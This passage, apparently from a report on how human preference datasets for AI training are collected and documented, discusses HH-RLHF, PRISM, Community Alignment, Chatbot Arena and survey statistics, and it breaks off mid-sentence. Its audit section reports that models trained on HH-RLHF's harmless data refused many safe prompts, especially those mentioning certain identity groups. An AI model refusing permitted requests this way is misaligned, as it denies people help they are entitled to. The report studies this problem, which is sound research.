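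For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the labeler's preference was "stronger than the weakest available". The longer instructions told labelers to press a button near the middle when two answers were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. Anthropic thus removed the comparisons that labelers found hardest to decide, and it didn't publish how many there were. Users can't restore these comparisons, and a reward model will probably look more accurate on the remaining ones than it would on everything the labelers saw. Labelers who found it upsetting to try to provoke harmful answers could switch to the helpfulness task, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

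Both companies also removed annotators. Bai and colleagues banned "a small number who were providing very low-quality data", and Stiennon and colleagues fired the lowest performers. Neither account states exactly how many were removed or whether their judgments stayed in the data.

### The answers on offer in PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM and Community Alignment both keep each labeler's judgments separate, but labelers can only choose among the answers they see. PRISM has 1,500 labelers, who typically made 19 comparisons each. Zhang and colleagues explain that 21 models supplied the answers in the first turn of a conversation, and that all later answers came from the model the labeler had preferred in that turn. Pooling all turns therefore mixes comparisons between different models with comparisons between answers from a single model.

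For Community Alignment, Meta gathered 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each conversation had two to four turns, and labelers chose one of four answers at each turn. Meta supplied some of the opening prompts, and labelers wrote the rest, along with every later prompt. They explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Quality control included a training phase, attention tests and human checks of the explanations, but the paper's main text does not report how many people failed.

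Datasets count comparisons differently. The typical Community Alignment labeler held 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons. Each conversation had two to four turns, so choosing one answer out of four must count as a single comparison. Each choice implies three pairs, the winner against each of the others, so the dataset holds close to 700,000 pairs of the kind HH-RLHF contains.

Developers normally sample several answers independently, but Meta used a different method because answers sampled that way often express similar values. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, the dataset cannot record the difference. To measure the problem, the researchers had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people in five countries,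 who chose among answers written to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when models generated four answers by ordinary sampling, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a single model for four answers with "diverse values" raised the share to 60%.

They then tested whether the choice of answers affects training. For PRISM's prompts, an AI judge picked whichever answer better matched a given set of values, such as traditional ones. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers barely moved toward those values, with win rates against the untrained model close to chance. With the deliberately varied answers, win rates rose to about 70–90%. The same judge labeled the training data and scored the results, and it was right on only 78–86% of a small hand-labeled test set, so the exact win rates are less reliable than the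 large gap between them. Even perfect documentation of the labelers could leave readers unaware of this coverage error in the answers.

### How Anthropic guided the labelers of HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF deserves a closer look because it is so widely reused. By the time of an outside audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Carr et al., 2025), the dataset had more than 1,000 citations and had helped train over 200 models.

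Anthropic hired US crowdworkers with the "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and freelancers from Upwork. Mechanical Turk supplied about 80% of the data, partly because it pays by the task, which rewards speed. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, so they checked samples of the workers' writing rather than their choices. They hoped that varied data from many people would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked dataset.

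Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but gave them less freedom with "helpful". In the longer instructions for the helpfulness task, it asked workers to look for the kind of help a friend or an expert would give, and included worked examples. It called $317 "a terrible response" to a user who wanted the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, because the model had no access to prices. A model giving advice about pets was not supposed to claim it had a son who knew about animals. Anthropic also told workers to avoid rewarding invented facts, websites and statistics.

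For the harmlessness task, Anthropic instructed workers to make the model say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things, but the published material contains no comparable guide to what counts as harm. Partway through the project, Anthropic messaged its select workers on Slack, suggesting that they ask for important information and "view factual inaccuracy as harmful". It also suggested nonsense questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, to see whether the model would object. Some workers may therefore have begun to count confident errors as harmful. Users of the dataset can't tell which comparisons were made after the message, or whether the person who made them had received it. Anthropic also discussed difficult cases with the select workers on Slack every day, but its paper reproduces only that one message.

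Publishing the instructions doesn't show that workers followed them. The longer version asks workers to fact-check specific claims, but Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with broken links. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The comparable figure for OpenAI's summaries was 77%, but the tasks differed, and OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had kept the labelers who agreed with its researchers. The gap is therefore weak evidence of which group was more careful.

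Anthropic had a good reason not to select workers by agreement. When workers reviewed each other's conversations, those who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, because the choice between answers was harder. A strict cutoff could have removed the people who supplied the most demanding conversations. But this argument would be easier to assess if Anthropic had released the reviews.

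The models that produced the answers also changed. The first part of the dataset has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, all between answers from an early model trained without RLHF. Later parts add 74,000 helpfulness comparisons from improved systems but only 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. In about 95% of the harmlessness comparisons, therefore, workers chose between two answers from the weakest model in the project.

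### An outside audit of HH-RLHF

Chehbouni and colleagues first used automated analysis to examine the content and found that the helpful part often concerned cooking, history or holidays, while the harmless part contained many slurs and crime-related words. They then grouped the workers' attempts to provoke harm into ten topic clusters, including theft, drugs, privacy and racist language. One cluster contained irrelevant material, such as questions about whether time flows only forward. Identity terms were also unevenly spread, with "Muslim" and "Jewish" more common in the harmless part and "old" and "young" more common in the helpful part.

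The auditors then developed categories on 400 conversations from the harmless part and used them to classify the preferred answers in a random 10% of its 42,000 conversations. Only 11.8% of these answers were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were unhelpful, such as repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. With about 4,200 conversations, chance error is at most about 1.5 percentage points either way. The classification itself is a larger source of uncertainty, because the auditors judged each conversation only once and no second reader checked the categories.

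Anthropic's protocol probably explains much of this result. Workers on the harmlessness task picked the more harmful answer, so the "preferred" answer is the one they did not pick, and they did not have to judge it good. The conversation then continued from the more harmful answer, so later comparisons started from an exchange that had already gone wrong. The early model's limited ability may explain many of the nonsensical replies.

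A reward model can still learn from a choice between two bad answers, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores. Training a model to imitate the preferred answers is riskier, because the model copies the nonsense and harmful content in them. The release is therefore safer for training reward models than for imitation, which a user who sees only a column of preferred answers could easily miss.

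To measure the effect on behavior, Chehbouni and colleagues used three older models, chosen because they had little or no earlier safety training. They trained each model on the helpful part alone, the full dataset, or a filtered version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms. They then tested the models on XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that only sound dangerous. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused.

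| Model | Prompts | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Safe | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Unsafe | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Safe | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Unsafe | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Safe | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| OPT 2.7B | Unsafe | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Adding the harmless part of the dataset made every model refuse far more unsafe requests, as intended, but the models also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. The auditors then inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 prompts about discrimination and sampled 25 replies to each prompt. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused safe prompts 92% of the time when they mentioned African Americans and 88% for "hispanic", but 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". These differences broadly match where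 the terms occur in the data.

The evidence that HH-RLHF can teach such differences is fairly strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. However, the auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also catches apologies for not understanding. They also trained the model to imitate the preferred answers before applying DPO, whereas Anthropic used the data to train a reward model. Some of the apologies may therefore come from copying the early model's confused replies.

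Removing the identity terms reduced refusals on safe prompts for two of the three models, and for GPT-2 the reduction held across almost every group. This supports the idea that the models had learned to link certain groups with harm. But refusals of unsafe prompts fell in all three models, so the filter may simply have weakened the safety training. Removing an equal number of other prompts from the same parts of the dataset would help separate the two explanations.

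Chehbouni and colleagues used Google Scholar's relevance ranking to choose 100 papers that cite the dataset's original paper. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data as a benchmark for training methods or cited the original paper as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or an "alignment tax", and presented it as a result of pursuing safety rather than a possible result of simplified goals or poor data. The ranking favors prominent papers, so these shares may not hold for everyone who has used the dataset.

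Some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is real, since a model can't both give and refuse instructions for murder. But in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic warned that asking workers to choose the more harmful answer made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised other developers to collect the better answer instead. They also reported that larger reward models did better on both goals at once and depended less on the exact mix of data. A researcher who knows these details would hesitate to treat the trade-off in HH-RLHF as a general fact about safety training.

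## Who supplies the judgments and who drops out

A preference dataset combines samples of people, prompts and answers. HH-RLHF, for example, depends on whom Anthropic hired, what those workers asked and which model replied. Coverage error can occur in any of the three samples.

### Labelers, prompts and answers

| Sample | What readers need to know |
|---|---|
| Labelers | The population they should represent, if any; the platforms, countries and languages the developer recruited from; the entry requirements; how many judgments each person made |
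| Prompts | Who wrote them and when; their languages and topics; how the developer sorted them into topics; which ones it removed |
| Answers | Which models and versions wrote them; how many answers each prompt had; the settings used to generate them; the rule for pairing them |

How a developer sorts its prompts matters because a change of method can look like a change in what people ask. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes 140,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on answers from two models. The share of prompts that tested instruction following had dropped, largely because LMArena had switched to a stricter model for assigning categories. The choice of answers matters too, as the earlier example of the grieving user showed.

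The effect of an unbalanced group of labelers is easy to calculate. Suppose a model has two equally large groups of users, and 70% of the first group prefer answer A to answer B, compared with 30% of the second. Users as a whole are evenly split, so the two answers should get the same reward score. But if the first group supplies 80% of the labels, the data show something else:

share preferring A = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

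Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate of 62% means a reward gap of ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49.

Training can magnify the error. Under the KL penalty described earlier, the optimal model's odds of giving A rather than B are the original odds multiplied by exp(gap / τ). If τ is 0.1, a gap of 0.49 multiplies the odds by about 130, whereas the correct gap of zero would leave them unchanged. Real training may stop short of this optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

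### When the choice to take part affects the labels

Labelers don't have to resemble users in every way. According to Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, a difference matters when the same characteristics, or related ones, affect both whether a person takes up the work and which labels they give. The people who take part will then tend to label differently from those who don't. The paper's example is a keen cyclist annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes, who may be more willing to label possible bike lane violations and also more likely to see a violation where others would not.

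There is evidence that crowdworkers differ from the general population and that labels vary with the characteristics of the labelers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite a 2012 study that found Mechanical Turk workers were younger and poorer than the US population and less likely to live in the South. In their AAPOR course, Eckman and colleagues add more recent findings that crowdworkers spend more time at home and more time alone. Conservative labelers were less likely to flag anti-Black language, and labelers in the United States were more likely than those in India to see a bird in an ambiguous image.

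Most of this evidence comes from classification tasks, not from comparisons of chatbot answers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter expect the problem to be worse for RLHF, because its annotators give opinions. This seems likely for questions about tone or politics and much less likely for arithmetic, but it is still a hypothesis.

They suggest three remedies. Developers can weaken the first arrow by recruiting more widely, although many people have no interest in labeling data. They can weaken the second by giving labelers more varied examples, test items and feedback, so that people with different backgrounds judge more alike. This is expensive, and it would defeat the purpose if the labelers are there to express the public's views. Finally, developers can accept that labelers differ and correct the balance afterwards with weights.

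### Weighting labels to match a population

A survey weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

weight = population share / sample share

In the two-group example, labels from the first group get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and labels from the second get 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted share preferring A is then 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, which is correct. But weighting adds random error, because the result now depends heavily on a few people's labels. Under a standard approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish, 1,000 labels weighted this way are about as precise as 640 unweighted ones.

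Eckman and colleagues adapted this idea to training data in a method called Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), which copies labels from underrepresented groups instead of weighting them. They tested it in the simulation mentioned earlier, in which an unbalanced pool of labelers barely changed the classifiers' accuracy but distorted their predicted probabilities.

The simulation started from 3,000 English-language tweets that real people had judged for offensive language and hate speech. For each tweet, the researchers took 12 judgments and calculated p, the share of people who called it offensive. They simulated two types of labeler. The less sensitive type called the tweet offensive with probability p − β, and the more sensitive type with probability p + β, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. The researchers varied β from 0.05 to 0.30 and built four training sets for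 each value of β.

| Training set | Labels per tweet from the less sensitive type | Labels per tweet from the more sensitive type |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, 9 labels | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, 12 labels | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, plus a copy of each |

PAIR starts from the unbalanced set with nine labels. The less sensitive type makes up two-thirds of those labels but half of the population, so its weight is 0.75 and the other type's is 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR keeps the first type's labels as they are and duplicates each label from the second.

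The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each set five times and measured how far its predicted probabilities were from p on 500 new tweets. For offensive language, models trained on the adjusted data did about as well as those trained on representative data, and their error did not grow with β, as it did for models trained on unbalanced data. PAIR did not help with hate speech on the full test set, probably because only about 17% of the original labels were positive. On tweets where 40–60% of people had said yes, the adjusted data improved the predicted probabilities for both offensive language and hate speech. This is encouraging, since people's backgrounds probably matter most when a case is unclear.

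The simulation was an easier test of PAIR than real labelers would be, because the researchers knew each simulated labeler's type and nothing else caused the labels to differ between groups. The copies also add no new opinions, so any mistake in those three labels counts twice. Eckman and colleagues did not test PAIR on preference data, where it may have a further side effect. Many preference datasets have one judgment per comparison, often from the person who wrote the prompt, so copying a group's judgments would also copy its prompts. A developer might want that, but it would change two of the three samples at once.

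Any kind of weighting requires knowing which group each label came from. If a developer reports that 80% of its labels came from the first group but does not mark which ones, a reader can calculate the weights but cannot apply them. Most public releases do not identify each label's group. HH-RLHF has no labeler codes, and OpenAI's summary data has codes but does not give the labelers' ages or nationalities.

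Even a release with full details might not be enough. Weighting reduces bias only if the recorded characteristics are related to the labels, and a census that records age and education may miss others that matter, such as trust in AI. Some crowdworkers also give false answers about themselves, often to protect their privacy. Weights also cannot represent people who never took part. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), a guide to Meta's software for weighting surveys, gives the example of a study of North America that surveys only people in the United States. No adjustment is likely to make its results represent Canadians.

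Machine learning researchers typically don't weight their labels, according to the AAPOR course. One reason is that they often collect only about three judgments on each of thousands of items, too few to represent a population on any single item. But a developer could still match the population across the whole dataset. The course also gives a stronger reason, which is that expertise matters more than representativeness for specialized tasks.

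### Refusals, dropouts and missing answers

In 1936, the *Literary Digest* polled 10 million Americans about the presidential election. About 2.4 million replied, and the magazine predicted a clear win for Alfred Landon, who lost to Franklin Roosevelt by a wide margin. Sarig and colleagues cite research that attributes most of the error to nonresponse, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to reply. The mailing list, which included magazine readers, club members and people with telephones, also left out many poorer voters.

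Nonresponse in labeling takes several forms. People may decline the task, fail an entry test, quit early or skip a comparison, or they may call it a tie and have the developer discard their answer. The same formula gives the resulting bias in each case:

bias = Cov(p, y) / mean(p)

Here y is a person's answer (1 if they prefer A, 0 if they prefer B), and p is the chance that the answer reaches the final data. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if people who prefer A are more likely to be included. If inclusion is unrelated to preference, the covariance is zero and there is no bias, however many people are missing.

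Suppose 60% of people favor A. A's supporters answer 90% of the time and B's supporters 60% of the time. Overall, 78% of people answer. The covariance is 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.78 = 0.072, so the bias is 0.072 / 0.78, or about 9 percentage points, and about 69% of the answers favor A. A direct count gives the same result, since 54 of every 78 answers favor A.

Labelers often decide when to stop, so the formula also applies with p replaced by the number of judgments each person makes. If people who like long answers also enjoy the work and stay longer, the data will overstate how much labelers like long answers, even if nobody refuses. Entry tests can create bias more directly. When candidates must match the company's preferences, as Llama 2's did, their inclusion depends on the answers themselves.

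Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, discuss an equivalent formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error in a survey's average depends on the fraction of the population that answered, the spread of opinion, and the correlation between answering and opinion. In a large population, even a huge number of answers may be a small fraction of the whole, so a slight correlation can cause a large error. Reinhart and Tibshirani's COVID-19 survey of Facebook users received about 250,000 US responses a week and still overestimated vaccination rates. Critics calculated that one week's sample estimated the national rate no more accurately than a random sample of 20 people would.

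Reinhart and Tibshirani accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they object to judging it by that task alone. They found that ranking the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did on March 27, 2021 would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people. A bias that is similar everywhere largely cancels out when the goal is to compare places. Bias in preference data could also cancel out when the data is used to rank models, but it wouldn't if, for example, labelers liked technical detail more than users do and only some of the models provided it.

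Readers usually can't calculate the covariance, because they don't know what the missing people would have chosen. They can still bound the bias if they know how many answers are missing. In the example, 54 of every 100 people answered and chose A, while 22 did not answer. The true share who prefer A is therefore between 54%, if all 22 would have chosen B, and 76%, if all 22 would have chosen A. The width of this range equals the missing share, so a dataset with 5% missing would have a range of 5 percentage points.

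To calculate such a range, a reader needs to know how many people the developer invited, how many declined, failed the entry test or quit, and how many comparisons each person received and answered. The developer should also report skips, ties and later deletions separately. Even if the developer reports a total of one million comparisons, readers outside the company can't work out how large the bias could be without knowing how many comparisons it started with.

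### Self-selected voters on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, relies entirely on volunteers. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two models, then picks one, calls a tie or votes that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024. The site has since passed 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, according to *$100M in eight months* by its chief executive, Angelopoulos.

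This is roughly one vote for every nine conversations. People can also use the site to chat without comparing models, so this ratio is not a response rate. Calculating a response rate would require knowing how many blind comparisons people abandoned before voting. If people tend to leave when two answers seem equally good, the votes will make models look more different than they are.

Chiang and colleagues expected most of their users to be hobbyists and researchers. The main fields in LMArena's 140,000-conversation release include the conversation, the vote and a code for each session, but no characteristics of the voter, so outsiders can't weight the votes to match a wider public. Extra votes make Arena's leaderboard more representative only if they come from kinds of people who were previously missing, although Arena tells visitors that more voting makes it more "reliable and representative".

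Voters also decide how long to stay. About 70% of votes in the release were the first in their session, while the longest session had 118 votes. Counting the later votes lowered the scores of all Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People who keep voting may have different tastes, but the task also changes after the first vote. Both new models receive the previous winner's answer as context. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline from the first vote to the second was much smaller when that answer came from another Gemini model, so the added context probably explains at least part of the effect.

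Published criticism of the site has focused on which models voters see. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed data on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, ten times the highest rate for the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They also estimated that Arena had silently removed 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had submitted models to Arena and began the investigation after one seemed to appear too rarely.

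Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. It promised to mark retired models clearly. It also disputed several figures, including a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Much of that disagreement is about what counts as open. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models that have public weights but are not fully open source. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%.

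Showing some models more often does not have to bias the ranking. Chiang and colleagues describe a method that weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site shows that pair of models. If one pair is four times as likely to appear as another, each vote on it gets a quarter of the weight. This works as long as every pair has some chance of appearing, but it can't produce new votes on a model that has left the site. The criticism of silent removals is therefore harder to answer than the criticism of unequal sampling. Unequal sampling also gives some companies more data about what voters like, and weighting the votes does not change that.

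Arena controls the probability that a pair of models will appear, but nobody knows the probability that a particular person will visit and vote. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is some reassurance about the quality of the votes but doesn't establish that the wider public would make the same choices.

### Ties, "don't know" and "both are bad"

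Labelers use neutral options at different rates depending on the task. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 550 people to choose between two ways of handling everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Of about 23,000 responses, 7% were neutral. The researchers counted each as half a vote for each side, and their main conclusions did not change when they left these responses out. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe a separate experiment in which half of the labelers had a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% used it, and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same.

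These low rates suggest that few people choose a neutral option to avoid thinking. Neutral responses can also be informative. In another project that Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite, labelers marked themselves as uncertain more often on some types of text, and the trained model also struggled with those types.

A low overall rate of ties can hide comparisons on which most people see no difference. Suppose 80 out of 100 labelers call two answers equal, 12 prefer A and 8 prefer B. If the developer discards the ties, A wins 60% of the remaining votes and the reward gap is about 0.41. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, A's share is 52% and the gap is only 0.08. Without a count of ties, a reader can't tell this pair from one on which 60 people preferred A and 40 preferred B.

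The "both are bad" option differs from the others because it lets voters judge the quality of the answers as well as compare them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters chose "both are bad" 17.1% of the time. Within the same pair of models, this share rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024.

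Chen and colleagues conclude that voters became harder to please. The rise also appeared among voters they could follow over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The evidence is good, but they identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Their data also did not include the text of the prompts, so although they controlled for language and difficulty tags, people may have asked harder questions in ways the tags missed.

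The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, so a developer who kept only those votes could still rank the models. But the developer would lose the evidence that voters increasingly found neither answer acceptable. Keeping the "both are bad" votes and their dates would also make it possible to correct for voters becoming harsher. When Chen and colleagues did this, using votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, the average upward trend for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

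## Labeler instructions, rating scales and unstable answers

Two labelers with the same tastes may give different answers if they work from different instructions or see different screens. Survey researchers treat such differences as measurement error and look for their causes in the mental steps between reading a question and recording an answer. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe four such steps: comprehension, retrieval, judgment and mapping.

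### How an answer forms

Suppose a user wants to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Reply A explains how to reduce the dose gradually, and reply B tells the user to call a doctor. A labeler has to say which reply is better.

During comprehension, the labeler works out what "better" means. Survey respondents often skip instructions and rarely click on definitions, especially when they think they already know the concept. Most people think they know what "helpful" means. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter therefore recommend putting definitions in the question itself and writing at an eighth-grade reading level or below. They point out that OpenAI's labeling screen for InstructGPT kept extra information on three of its questions behind links or pop-up text, which labelers may never have opened. Survey teams spend weeks or months testing whether people understand a question as intended. Eckman and colleagues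 say in their AAPOR course that labelers are commonly given a PDF, with no feedback and no chance to ask questions.

Next, the labeler retrieves relevant knowledge, including whatever they remember from the guidelines. Examples help labelers remember but can also narrow what they consider. When a survey question lists only common examples, people tend to leave out less common ones. Labelers also rely too heavily on the examples in their guidelines, which can make a model look better than it is, presumably because the test items follow the same examples.

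The labeler then has to weigh safety against usefulness. Many people have no ready opinion on this and form one on the spot from whatever stands out. If the previous comparison contained a dangerous reply, A may look harmless beside it, which survey researchers call a contrast effect. The dangerous reply may instead make the labeler more suspicious of A, which is called assimilation.

Finally, the labeler maps the judgment onto the scale. If the scale has no option for a tie, a labeler who sees no difference must still report one. Survey respondents also take shortcuts, such as choosing the first acceptable option or avoiding answers that trigger follow-up questions. If a developer required a written explanation after every "much better", labelers might learn to choose "slightly better" instead. Ratings and direct comparisons can also conflict. In experiments that Ghafouri and colleagues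 cite, people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher rating. Comparisons that a developer derives from ratings may therefore differ from those the same labelers would have made directly.

### Rulebooks and personal opinions

In the medicine example, the developer could instruct labelers to prefer any reply that sends the user to a doctor, or ask them which reply they would rather receive. The dataset may record "B better" either way, but the label means that B fits the rule in the first case and that the labeler liked B more in the second.

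If 70 out of 100 labelers choose B under the rule, the other 30 made a mistake or found the rule unclear, and the developer can respond with training or better wording. If the labelers were giving their own opinions, 30 people wanted the advice on reducing the dose, and training them to choose B would destroy the information the developer paid for. If all 100 choose B under the rule, the rule is easy to apply, but users may still dislike the answer.

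Chew and colleagues draw the same contrast between a true value that belongs to the item and one that belongs to each labeler. A rulebook suits labelers who extend the designers' judgment, the first of Coyne's three jobs, while asking for opinions suits labelers who have some authority over how the model behaves. Many projects mix the two, as Anthropic did in its instructions for HH-RLHF. The 63% agreement rate between its researchers and the workers could therefore reflect careless work or different tastes.

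Asking people to draw on their own experience may change their labels. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 participants given such a prompt rated scenarios as more harmful on average (3.12) than 44 controls did (2.78). The prompt raised ratings by 0.28 among people with relevant lived experience and by 0.40 among those without it. Among the controls, these two groups differed by only 0.20, so the prompt seems to have mattered more than lived experience. The evidence is modest, with 104 participants and p = 0.029. Ratings of each scenario also varied more in the prompted group, but that group supplied more ratings per scenario, which tends to increase measured variation.

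### The same tweets on five different screens

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested how much screen layout matters when the definitions stay the same. They randomly assigned 917 US crowdworkers to one of five versions of a task in which labelers marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All workers read the same tutorial, and each judged up to 50 tweets. Each of the 3,000 tweets received three judgments in every version, which left 44,900 judgments after the researchers omitted some corrupted records.

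The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, separately on the labels from each version. They tested each trained model on 750 other tweets with labels from all five versions. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's success rates on tweets that have the label and tweets that don't.

| Version | Called offensive | Called hate speech | Balanced accuracy, offensive | Balanced accuracy, hate speech |
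|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

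The single screen produced the lowest rates of both labels. This fits survey research on tick-all-that-apply questions, where people often choose one or two reasonable options and barely look at the rest. But some people tend to say yes to separate yes/no questions whatever the content, so the higher rates in the other versions could come from more careful reading, from this habit, or from both.

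Eckman, Plank and Kreuter take the result as evidence that splitting the task improves the data, partly because models trained on version B did better than those trained on version A. For offensive language, models trained on version A did worst even when tested on version A's own labels, so a mismatch between training and test labels doesn't explain the gap. But higher accuracy only shows that the labels were easier to predict, which could also happen if labelers shared a habit of saying yes. Kern and colleagues are more cautious about which labels are right. Layout adds error if each tweet has one correct label, but if the versions are equally valid, the choice of layout changes the concept that the model learns.

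They also compared the majority labels from different versions using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. These low values are not all due to layout, because each majority comes from only three people, and another three using the same screen would also have disagreed with them on some tweets. The overall rates in the table are better evidence of layout's effect, because random differences between labelers largely cancel out over about 9,000 judgments.

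The experiment tested classification, not preference comparisons, and its effects may not carry over at the same size. Someone comparing two replies has to favor one, so there is no overall rate of "yes" answers that could change. Labelers could still favor the reply on the left or the middle of the scale. Survey research gives a reason to expect larger effects in preference data, since wording and order affect opinions more than reports of fact. Ghafouri and colleagues ran a test closer to human feedback, in which people rated the harmfulness of requests in two wordings. Ratings shifted significantly for one of the two pairs, but 15 participants are too few to estimate reliably how large such effects usually are.

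### Question order and item order

Beck and colleagues found a similar effect in 2022, in an experiment that Kern and colleagues summarize. Labelers called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it followed the question about offensive language. The order hardly changed the share of tweets they called offensive, which was 33.8% when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second.

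Item order also matters. In 2024, Beck and colleagues reported that labelers flagged fewer tweets as hateful or offensive as they worked through a set. Their design could not establish why. Labelers may have tired, or they may have judged later tweets against worse ones they had already seen. A labeler for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) described the second process, noticing that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the next texts lower subjectivity scores than they might have otherwise. One person's recollection is weak evidence, but it matches what survey researchers call a contrast effect.

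Developers can reduce the harm by showing items in a different random order to each labeler. Order still affects the answers, but it no longer pushes every labeler's answers in the same direction. For example, suppose labelers comparing two replies choose the left-hand one 60% of the time when they see no difference. If one model's replies always appear on the left, that model gets an advantage of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, over an equally good model under the Bradley-Terry formula. The advantage disappears if each model appears on the left half the time.

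The order of comparisons is harder to randomize in conversations. HH-RLHF's workers chose a reply and then continued from it, so each comparison depended on the ones before it. A reader would need the order and time of each comparison to check whether labelers' standards drifted.

### Answers without a stable preference

Some answers are unstable because the labeler has no preference, and a better screen can't fix that. Ghafouri and colleagues base this argument partly on a 1964 study of public opinion, which found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues divide labelers' responses into four types.

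| Type | What happens | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The labeler has no preference but answers to complete the task | Wildly different answers to the same trivial item | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The labeler forms a preference on the spot | The answer changes with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
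| Measurement artifact | The labeler misreads the item or the task | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the labelers |
| Genuine preference | The labeler reports a real view or taste | Similar answers over time and across wordings | Use it for training |

To tell these apart, a developer can show a labeler the same item again, reword it, swap the order of the two replies, or compare answers to different items that involve the same value. None of these checks reveals whether two labelers understand "helpful" differently, because each may apply their own meaning consistently. Detecting that difference requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

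Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that labelers whose repeated answers match only about half the time are probably giving non-attitudes. But people also reverse themselves when two replies are close. If a labeler would choose reply A 75% of the time, the chance that two independent choices match is:

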